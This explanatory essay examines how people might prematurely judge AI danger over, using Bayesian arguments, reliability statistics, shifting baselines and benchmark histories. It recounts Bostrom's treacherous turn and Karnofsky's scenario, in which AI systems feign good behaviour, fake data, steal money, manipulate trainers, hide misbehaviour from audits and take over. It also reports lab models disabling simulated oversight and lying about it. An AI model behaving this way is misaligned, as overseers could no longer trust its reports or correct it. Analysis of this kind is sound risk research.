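# How people could conclude too early that AI danger has passed

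## What it means to conclude too early that AI danger has passed

Researchers, company executives and officials have warned for years that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm, and some of them think it could lead to human extinction. Others believe the danger was never large. Whichever side is right, companies and governments have to keep deciding how much caution AI needs, and they could make the mistake of relaxing their precautions before the evidence supports it.

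*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers many dangers, of which misuse, accidents and loss of control matter most here. Misuse means that somebody uses AI to do harm on purpose, for example to run a scam, break into a computer network or get help with a biological weapon. An accident is a failure that nobody intended, as when a system invents a fact or writes faulty code and someone relies on it. In a loss of control, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain it only with extreme losses or not at all. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, but loss of control remains a hypothesis, which some experts find implausible and others take seriously enough to discuss human extinction. Anyone who claims that AI danger has passed should therefore specify which danger they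 mean.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers score and compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. They also run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to do it. Those are separate questions, since a model may be able to write malicious software but reliably refuse, or may comply but write it badly.

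### What makes an all-clear premature

An all-clear is a judgement, stated or acted on, that a danger is over or was never serious. Many all-clears will never be announced. A company gives one when it quietly drops a safeguard because its staff no longer see the point, even if its executives say otherwise in public.

It is premature to conclude that AI danger has passed if the evidence available at the time does not support that conclusion, whatever happens later. In the same way, an inspector who approves a bridge without looking at it has made a bad decision, even if the bridge never falls. If the inspector did every check known at the time, approving the bridge may have been a good decision even if it later fell.

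People find this standard hard to apply. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) reported five studies in which students read about medical decisions and monetary gambles and how each turned out. Although the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, they rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent when the result was good. The same habit would distort any argument about AI. Earlier decisions to relax will look wise after each quiet year, but after a single disaster even reasonable reassurances would look foolish.

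This definition doesn't assume that AI is dangerous. Someone could give an all-clear on bad grounds and still be right by luck, because the danger really was small. Warnings can also go beyond the evidence, and that does harm too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

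### Not yet, smaller, or dealt with

People who say the danger has passed may mean that it has not arrived yet, that it is smaller than they used to think, or that somebody has dealt with it. Each claim needs different evidence and has different implications.

The most modest claim is that the danger has not arrived yet. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. This judgement applies only to the systems of that time and has to be reassessed with each new generation of models. Anyone who cancels preparations because of it is treating it as an all-clear.

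Anyone who says the danger is smaller than previously thought needs to explain why the old estimate was too high. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He now thinks current models are more aligned than he had expected. The same article gives a more general reason for optimism, which is that models first learn from vast quantities of human writing and seem to pick up a working understanding of human values from it. In 2019, leading researchers were still unsure how to achieve that. This is a real argument for a lower estimate, but even 5% is a one-in-twenty chance of extinction, and few people would say that means the danger has passed.

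The strongest claim is that the danger has been dealt with. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* he argues that alignment with developers' intentions "is basically happening", though he admits that he is not fully convinced. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, shares much of this optimism but writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." Leike's reason is that most present methods depend on researchers being able to read and understand what their models produce. Researchers still can, but Leike expects many of these methods to stop working in the same way once models do things their makers cannot follow.

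If safeguards have dealt with a danger, they have to stay in place. A town that no longer floods because it built a dyke has no reason to pull the dyke down, but someone who believes the floods were never a serious danger will see it as a waste of money. That belief is easy to confuse with the belief that the dyke works, because both fit many years without a flood.

### Bostrom's scenario

The best-known account of people concluding too early that AI danger has passed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. It begins as AI systems gradually start to run trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. They mostly do what people want, but occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a military drone fires at civilians.

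In Bostrom's scenario, investigators trace early AI accidents to errors of judgement by the AI. Some people call for regulation, while others want better-engineered systems with more common sense. Industry momentum keeps development going, and the systems become safer as they improve. Smarter cars crash less, and smarter weapons kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that the smarter the AI, the safer it is. Bostrom stresses that this lesson looks respectable because it is "based on science, data, and statistics, not armchair philosophizing".

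Then a group of researchers makes progress towards general machine intelligence. They test an early version in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot affect the outside world. It behaves well, and its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent. By this time anybody who objects is in a weak position, because earlier alarmists repeatedly predicted intolerable harm and were wrong, and the trend so far contradicts them. Whole industries and scientific careers also depend on the technology, and the researchers have invested too much to turn back. After the final tests go as well as they could, the researchers release the system and it destroys them.

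Bostrom calls this last step the treacherous turn. The AI cooperates while it is weak, and when it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world according to its own goals. The statistics in the story were accurate, but they described accidents caused by incompetence, which greater intelligence does reduce. Harm from a system that competently pursues the wrong goal grows with intelligence. The earlier record contained no cases of this harm because no earlier system was capable enough to cause it.

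In the most familiar version of the treacherous turn, the AI pretends to be friendly so that people will let it out. Bostrom warns against reading the idea so narrowly. An AI might malfunction on purpose, in a way that teaches its engineers a false lesson and leads them to trust the next system, which will have similar goals. The AI also need not be deceptive at first. Suppose its goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it can do so only by being helpful, and its good behaviour is sincere. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. It might start to hide things only at that point. A lie detector used a year earlier would have found no deception, because the AI was still sincere.

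If a safe system and a treacherous one would both pass every test, passing tests cannot reassure anybody, and it is hard to say what could. Anyone who cites the treacherous turn to dismiss good results should explain which results would count as evidence of safety.

### Karnofsky's falling chart

Nine years later, Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) told a similar story set in the AI industry. It starts with customer-service systems that give false information, offer dangerous advice or insult people. Companies train them not to, and these faults become rarer. Some observers celebrate because the market seems to reward safety, so they see no need to worry about companies neglecting it.

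As the systems grow more capable and begin to do scientific research, including research on AI, their faults change. The systems now fake data to make their own algorithms look better, steal money through security holes, and manipulate the people who train them. Companies again train against whatever they catch, and the incidents again become rarer. In the story, though, the systems have learned mainly to avoid getting caught.

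Karnofsky then imagines an argument between two people at an AI company, A and B. B fears a disaster. A shows a chart in which concerning incidents become much less frequent as the models become more powerful. A argues that if the trend continues, a big enough model should essentially never have an incident. B answers that the same trend would appear if the systems had become cleverer and more patient, so that nobody notices what they do.

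The number of incidents on a chart can fall because AI systems misbehave less or because they hide it better, since the chart counts only the incidents that people noticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that systems misbehave 100 times a month and people catch 80 cases. If training cuts the misbehaviour to 10 cases and people still catch 80% of them, the count falls to 8. The count also falls to 8 if the systems still misbehave 100 times but hide it so well that people catch only 8 cases. To tell these apart, someone has to know what share of the cases people catch, which the chart doesn't show. Karnofsky adds a possibility in between, that the systems may have learned to behave whenever they expect to get caught. That would be useful if audits were frequent, but it would be weak evidence of how the systems would behave if no audit could stop them.

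A asks for evidence that the systems are hiding something. B thinks this is backwards, and that a company imposing such a risk on the world should have to show that the risk is low. Much of the real dispute about AI is over who has to prove what. B's best hope for settling it is research that examines a model's internal workings directly, but in the story the people who do that research have spent a week on a system that stole money and still cannot explain why. Meanwhile, A's company has competitors, and it carries on, as do they. AI systems end up managing corporate finances and military strategy. Much stronger warnings come later, but by then events are moving too fast for anyone to act on them, and the AIs take over.

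In a companion essay, *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky explains why tests of AI might mislead in ways that tests of cars do not. A crash test predicts real crashes fairly well, and if it fails to, the usual result is a handful of accidents and a recall. With AI there are four difficulties:

- The Lance Armstrong problem: good behaviour and well-hidden bad behaviour look alike, as they did with the cyclist who doped for years.
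- The King Lear problem: a system may behave well while people have power over it and differently once it has power over them, and nobody can safely run that test.
- The lab mice problem: researchers have to learn about powerful future systems by experimenting on weaker present ones.
- The first contact problem: nobody has ever dealt with anything vastly more capable than people, so methods that work on human-like AI may fail beyond it, and fail silently.

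The lab mice problem has eased since Karnofsky wrote that few systems seemed to deceive their supervisors. Researchers now have some of the behaviour they wanted to study, though only in artificial settings. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory experiments in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

Bostrom's and Karnofsky's scenarios are hypothetical. They show that this kind of error is possible, but they are not evidence that anyone is making it. Karnofsky acknowledges that the details of his are very unlikely to match the future, that the argument for worry is not "anywhere near watertight", and that ordinary training might work as intended. Parts of the present do resemble the chart. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026), in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, finds that more capable models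 are also more aligned, though not by enough to match the higher stakes, and Leike reports that misbehaviour fell from model to model during 2025. These results fit A's reading as well as B's, and whether they deserve trust depends on how the companies obtained them.

### Who can act on an all-clear

Companies can act first and most directly on a conclusion that the danger has passed. They can release a model, loosen its safeguards, give it more access to their own systems, or move researchers from safety to other work. Anthropic has published its judgements of risk in a form that outsiders can follow. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating of misalignment risk to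 "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company also had no plan to release a stronger internal model, though it was not slowing development broadly.

Some actions people take because they think AI danger has passed can't be undone, even if they later change their minds. A company can restore a safeguard it has dropped, but once it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall those copies.

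Governments can decline to pass laws, repeal existing ones, or stop paying for independent tests. They can also leave safety to voluntary promises, as most did at the start of 2026. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. If he is right, a government could hear accurate reports that alignment is solvable, decide regulation is unnecessary, and so remove the pressure that would have led companies to solve it.

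The public has less formal power, but voters and customers decide how much politicians and companies gain from being cautious. People who believe the danger is over will ask fewer questions about candidates and products, and will let AI systems do more of their work unchecked.

The actions of all these groups also change the risk they are judging. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", in a remark quoted by Transformer. If he is right, a low estimate may be correct only while people keep working as if the risk were higher, and an announcement that the danger has passed would become false if it led them to stop.

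## What years without a catastrophe can and cannot show

Someone could argue that the danger from AI has passed because experts issued warnings, years went by, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, helps to show how strongly those years support that conclusion.

### How much a quiet period should change a belief

To use Bayes' rule, start with the probability that a hypothesis is true before the new evidence comes in, which statisticians call the prior. Multiply it by the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the overall probability of seeing it. If D stands for "AI is dangerous" and Q for "the period was quiet", the rule is

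P(D | Q) = P(Q | D) × P(D) ÷ P(Q)

where the vertical bar means "given that".

In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe eventually. If AI is safe, a quiet period is certain. If it is dangerous, a quiet period is still 90% likely, because the systems so far have been too weak to do much. Out of 1,000 such worlds, AI is dangerous in 200, and 180 of those have a quiet period. All 800 safe worlds have one too. So 180 of the 980 quiet worlds are dangerous, which means the quiet period should lower the estimate from 20% to about 18%.

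Suppose instead that dangerous AI had only a 30% chance of causing no catastrophe by now. Then only 60 of the 860 quiet worlds are dangerous, and the estimate falls to about 7%.

The two cases differ only in the likelihood ratio, which is 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. This ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Quiet years count only against theories that predicted trouble by now, but they can count heavily. If a theory gave catastrophe a 50% chance every year, five quiet years would cut a 20% belief in it to under 1%. A believer in Bostrom's treacherous turn, however, expects calm until the catastrophe itself, so quiet years give almost no reason to revise that belief. They don't support it either, since safe AI would also produce calm. The believer needs some other evidence for it.

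People on both sides can argue unfairly from years without a catastrophe. If someone expected disaster within five years and says in the sixth that its absence was always likely, they have changed their theory. Anyone who says that the absence refutes the warnings has to show that the people who gave them expected a catastrophe by now.

### The rule of three

Bayes' rule needs a prior, and people disagree about priors. Statisticians can also calculate, without one, which failure rates a clean record rules out. Suppose a surgeon has performed 100 operations without a certain complication. If the true rate were 3%, each operation would have a 97% chance of avoiding the complication, and the chance of avoiding it in all 100 would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make the surgeon's record even less likely, so 3% is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

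For n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per trial is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this approximation, the "rule of three", in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read a report of zero complications, and gave it for samples of more than 30 cases.

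An upper bound on a risk is higher than the best estimate of it. After 100 clean operations, a statistician with no prior idea of the rate might estimate it at about 1%, and one who knew the operation well might go much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information. It would be wrong, for instance, to present the highest risk of an AI catastrophe that the record allows as the expected risk.

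To apply the rule to AI, we have to decide what counts as a trial. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and if each year since then is one trial, there have been four. That is too few for the shortcut, but the full formula gives an upper bound of 53% a year. Hardly anyone believes the risk was that high, but people base that judgment on what they know about the systems, because four years without a catastrophe are too few to support it.

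Counting from 1956, when researchers met at Dartmouth College to found the field, gives 70 years without a catastrophe and an upper bound of about 4% on the yearly chance of one. But in most of those years no program could have caused a catastrophe, whatever its makers did. Counting chatbot conversations instead gives billions of cases and a tiny upper bound per conversation. That is useful evidence about the harm a single conversation can do, but it shows little about loss of control, because an ordinary conversation gives no opportunity for it.

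### Why nobody can test for very rare failures

Engineers met this problem in aircraft software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discussed a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

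Littlewood and Strigini asked how much testing it would take to confirm such a figure. They assumed that failures come at a constant rate and that the tester begins with no idea what the rate is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is then

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

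A tester who trusts the design can start from a more hopeful prior, but then the conclusion depends mostly on that prior. In one example, a tester runs a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To conclude this, the tester must have put the chance at 46% before the test began.

Finding and fixing faults improves a system less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the rare ones stay hidden. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except another long run without failures. Replacing an AI model changes far more than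 fixing a bug does.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made far more simulated testing feasible, but this made it more important that engineers could trust the simulation and the method for checking its results. They also said that how low a failure rate people can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can collect, and rejected the common reading of their work as setting one fixed limit for all software. Some complex software has been very reliable. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

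### When the danger changes from year to year

The calculations so far treat the chance of failure as constant. Littlewood and Strigini thought that experience with earlier products supports confidence in a new product only if the new one closely resembles them, and they knew of no way to measure how similar two programs are. AI companies build each new model to do things the last one couldn't.

For a danger that changes, the useful quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. This rate might rise if, as the economist Li Gan assumes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), more capable models are more likely to pursue goals nobody meant them to have and are harder to control. Gan also separates the danger of having a given model in the world, which grows over time, from the danger of moving to a stronger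 one, which grows with each gain in capability. If Gan is right, a year with no catastrophe and no new model is evidence about the existing model but only weak evidence about the next.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hazard is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). The first five years add up to 3.1%, which gives about a 3% chance of catastrophe. The next five add up to 99.2%, which gives a chance of about 63% for anyone who has survived the first five. (If the yearly figures were plain probabilities rather than rates, it would be 71%.)

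A hazard that stays level or falls can produce the same first five years:

| Hazard | Yearly figure, years 1–5 | Chance of catastrophe, years 1–5 | Chance in years 6–10, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 0.1% rising to 1.6% | 3% | 63% |
| Stays level | 0.62% | 3% | 3% |
| Halves every year | 1.6% falling to 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% |

In all three cases, five quiet years had a 97% chance, so those years give no reason to prefer one row to another, even though the rows describe very different futures. Choosing between the top and bottom rows requires some other reason to think that safeguards are, or are not, improving faster than the danger grows, as they do in the bottom row. Gan's model allows for either, because safety research in it lowers the hazard of every later AI model by an amount that nobody has measured.

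Later quiet years would be stronger evidence of safety than early ones, because a growing danger becomes harder to reconcile with a quiet record. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief in the doubling hazard and otherwise thinks AI is safe. Five quiet years would lower that belief only to 19.5%, but ten would lower it to about 8%. If the hazard is real, though, those later years are also when the catastrophe would happen.

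### What people learn from experience

Few people do these calculations. They judge a technology partly by their own experience with it, and experiments suggest that this leads them to give rare events too little weight. In the 2004 paper *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between gambles. Each student saw three of the six problems.

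Half the students read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which drew an outcome from a different gamble when clicked. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money. The share of students who chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points.

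In the problem most like a rare disaster, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. It was taken by 36% of the students who had read the odds, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking.

Most students stopped clicking early. They made a median of 15 draws per problem across both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Small samples make this likely, because someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a one-in-ten event. The students' choices also fitted the later half of their draws better than the earlier half, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the latest things a person has seen.

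Fox and Hadar questioned in 2006 whether this finding was psychological, suggesting that the students had simply drawn unlucky samples. Barron and Ursino (2013) recount this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* and argue that the effect goes beyond unlucky sampling. The dispute matters less for AI, because people who have lived through a few years without a catastrophe also have a small sample and, unlike the students, can't choose to enlarge it.

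These were small bets in which the rare events had chances of between 2.5% and 20%. Catastrophes may be far rarer, and people think about them differently. The experiment also doesn't simply support people who worry about AI, because the students who read the odds chose as if they gave rare events too much weight. Hertwig and colleagues compare parents who read that a vaccine causes seizures in one child in 14,000 with doctors who have vaccinated many children and hardly ever seen a seizure. An engineer who works with AI every day and someone who has only read about its dangers might disagree for the same reason, and either could be wrong.

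### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Some people argue that a past without catastrophe offers no reassurance, because if AI or anything else had wiped out humanity, no one would be here to notice. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this argument mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like this, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on only 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still had people, 50 would have an eruption in their past, or one in eleven. People who took that share as the true rate would estimate the chance of an eruption at 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. For events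 that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should place no confidence in estimates from history.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this argument against people who point out, in debates about AI and elsewhere, that earlier predictions of the end of the world have failed. If the argument worked, no number of years without a catastrophe would count as evidence against extinction.

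The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), and argues that the frequency of eruptions in a long enough record is a fair guide to the true rate. Thomas accepts that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence of a low rate, because people are more likely to survive where eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

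Suppose people know that an eruption kills everyone nine times out of ten, and they find one eruption in the last eleven periods. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is one in two or one in eleven. Among worlds where people survive all eleven periods, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two as if it is one in eleven. Ćirković and colleagues had this effect in mind. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven. Combined, the two ratios favour one in eleven by about 72 to 1.

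Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth and would exist whether or not its inhabitants died out. The Martian can plainly learn from the Earth's long survival that fatal eruptions are rare. A person on Earth with the same geological facts differs from the Martian only in knowing "I am the one on Earth", and Thomas sees no reason for that to change the estimate. Thomas expects this step to be controversial. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from facts about who one is, especially when the event in question affects how many people ever live.

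If Thomas is right, and the argument from evidence seems the stronger one, it would be wrong to dismiss years without a catastrophe just because no one would have survived to record one. Most of the AI disasters that people fear would leave survivors anyway, and they could see what had happened. So people whose predictions of disaster have failed lose a convenient excuse. But a few quiet years are still weak evidence that AI is safe, because even dangerous AI would probably not have caused a catastrophe in that time.

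### When a quiet record should reassure

Humanity's long survival all but rules out a high yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one-in-14,000 chance of ending the species each year, it would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall therefore conclude in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) that the yearly risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000, and probably below one in 87,000.

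This works because the record is so long that the risks it rules out would very likely have shown up in it, and because people today face natural dangers no worse than those their ancestors faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked for the survivorship bias that Ćirković and colleagues described. In their simplest model, correcting for it changed the bound by less than a factor of two. Their bound does not cover dangers that people have created, which earlier generations never had to survive.

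A clean record can justify the same kind of trust in an AI system, on a smaller scale. Suppose a bank uses one unchanged model to sort customers' letters, and its staff check 300,000 of them and would notice any serious mistake. If they find none, the rule of three puts the rate of serious mistakes below one in 100,000, and the bank could reasonably start checking fewer letters. If the bank then installed a new model, or allowed the old one to move customers' money, it would have to start counting again.

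## How gradual progress and changing benchmarks hide the total change

Few people reassess the danger from scratch when a company releases a new AI model. The last model caused no disaster and the new one usually seems only slightly more capable, so people expect no disaster from it either. That is reasonable for a single release. But suppose, for illustration, that each new model has a 98% chance of being as safe as the one before. Over 20 releases, the chance that every model meets that standard is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. Someone who considers only the latest release sees a 2% risk each time, and may never notice that the chance of at least one model being less safe than the one before is about 33%.

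### Shifting baselines

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar mistake in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that fisheries scientists treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. Each generation may measure the losses in its own time correctly and still not know how many fish the sea once held. Pauly thought old anecdotes could help, such as one about a colleague's grandfather in the 1920s, who was annoyed that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets.

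If something rises by the same amount, r, every year, and people compare it with its level k years ago, the change they notice is r × k, however long the rise goes on. For example, if the climate warms by 0.05°C a year and people think of the weather four years ago as normal, it will seem 0.2°C warmer than normal even after 80 years, when it is 4°C warmer than at the start. If the yearly rise gets bigger, so does the change people notice, so a shifting baseline hides steady change better than accelerating change.

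### How fast unusual weather becomes normal

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly people's sense of normal temperatures changes. They searched 2.18 billion Twitter posts, written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, for mentions of the weather. For each county and week, they compared the number of weather posts with how far the temperature was from its 1981–1990 average for that county and time of year.

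People posted more about the weather when cold weeks were unusually cold, or when hot, humid weeks were unusually hot. If a county had such temperatures for about five years in a row, people there stopped remarking on them. Their posts were consistent with a baseline of the weather from two to eight years earlier, weighted toward the more recent of those years.

People might have stopped posting because they had adapted and no longer minded the weather. To check this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years, so the temperatures seem to have stopped surprising people without becoming any more pleasant. Moore and colleagues then applied the shifting baseline to climate projections with very high emissions. In these projections, the country is much warmer by 2100 than it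 was in 1981–2010, but only slightly warmer than what people would be used to by then, and in 26% of years it is cooler than they expect.

A baseline from two to eight years ago couldn't hide progress in AI. Counting back from December 2026, that period runs from late 2018 to late 2024, and anyone who compared today's models with the AI of those years would notice a huge difference. A shifting baseline could hide the progress only if people reset it within months. Perhaps they do, because companies release new models so often and advertise each as an improvement on the last, but tweets about the weather aren't evidence of that. Tweets also show what people find worth mentioning, which may differ from what they want governments to do. Moore and colleagues add that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. A visible AI disaster would probably also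 be harder to get used to than small improvements in chatbots.

### Gradual and either-or displays

How people see a trend depends partly on how it is graphed. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told participants about a fictional town with a tradition of skating on the lake in winter. Some participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two datasets to have equally strong trends.

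Participants who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, according to SciComm Bites' summary, *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With data from real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Across experiments with 799 people, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), which psychologists would call small to moderate. Springer Nature Communities' *Informing the Boiling Frog* reports that the lake group also perceived a larger rise in temperature than the group that saw the temperatures themselves.

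The researchers suspected that the lake graph creates an illusion of a sudden shift. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the lake graph said there was a point where the pattern clearly changed, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph.

The lake group's picture wasn't necessarily more accurate. *Know Your Stripes?* (2025) studied "climate stripes", a row of coloured bars that turn from blue to red as the world warms. Participants already thought the world had warmed much more than it has, and those who saw the stripes for the first time gave even higher estimates. A dramatic display may correct people who underestimate a trend, but it may also mislead others.

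A chart of rising benchmark scores resembles the temperature graph, and a list of things AI can do now but couldn't do last year resembles the lake graph. The list would probably impress people more, but Liu and colleagues did not test this with AI, nor did they test whether either graph changed what people did. Companies' danger thresholds are also either-or measures, so a model can become much more capable without crossing one.

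### The AI effect

People who follow AI also change their minds about which abilities matter. The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), describes critics responding to each new achievement by saying that it isn't really thinking.

Critics are sometimes right to drop a benchmark after a machine meets it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and it could do nothing except play chess. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned that a program can play it well without being generally intelligent.

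In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine could show intelligence by passing for a person in written conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of this Turing test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to act like a particular kind of human, which means they picked it more often than the real person. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

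In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that researchers valued the Turing test because they assumed any machine able to pass would be humanlike in important ways and could automate many complex tasks. Language models can arguably pass but only weakly meet those expectations, so the test matters less than it did. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI researchers to mountaineers who reach what looked like the summit and find that the real one is further on. They argue that good benchmarking unavoidably involves what critics call moving the goalposts.

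This is a good reason to drop the Turing test as a measure of intelligence. But the test also measures whether people can tell a machine from a person, which matters for fraud and manipulation. Someone who dismisses the 2025 result because chatbots don't "really" think may miss this risk.

People are now having similar arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has many definitions. One is a system that can do all economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that goal to keep receding, because once machines do a task cheaply, people move to other work and the automated task loses much of its value. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, avoids part of this problem by first defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there.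 Its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, so they are harder to describe, and if people can't say clearly what is missing, they will also find it hard to agree on when AGI has arrived.

### The life of two benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, because leading models had come close to full marks on older exams. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Spread evenly over those 22 months, the rise is 3 percentage points a month, which would hardly seem worth mentioning.

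The total overstates the change somewhat, partly because Fable 5.2 could use tools. The exam's makers had also thrown out questions that the models of the time could answer, which guaranteed low scores at first. Even so, AI can now answer most of these questions, which experts wrote to defeat it.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix for each, and automated tests check whether it works. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024, its GPT-4o solved 33% of the problems, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5. For much of that time, companies quoted their scores on it to show how well their models could program. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. The research group Epoch AI gives the reasons in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026): models had seen some of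 the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so it is hard to tell whether 81% was too high or too low.

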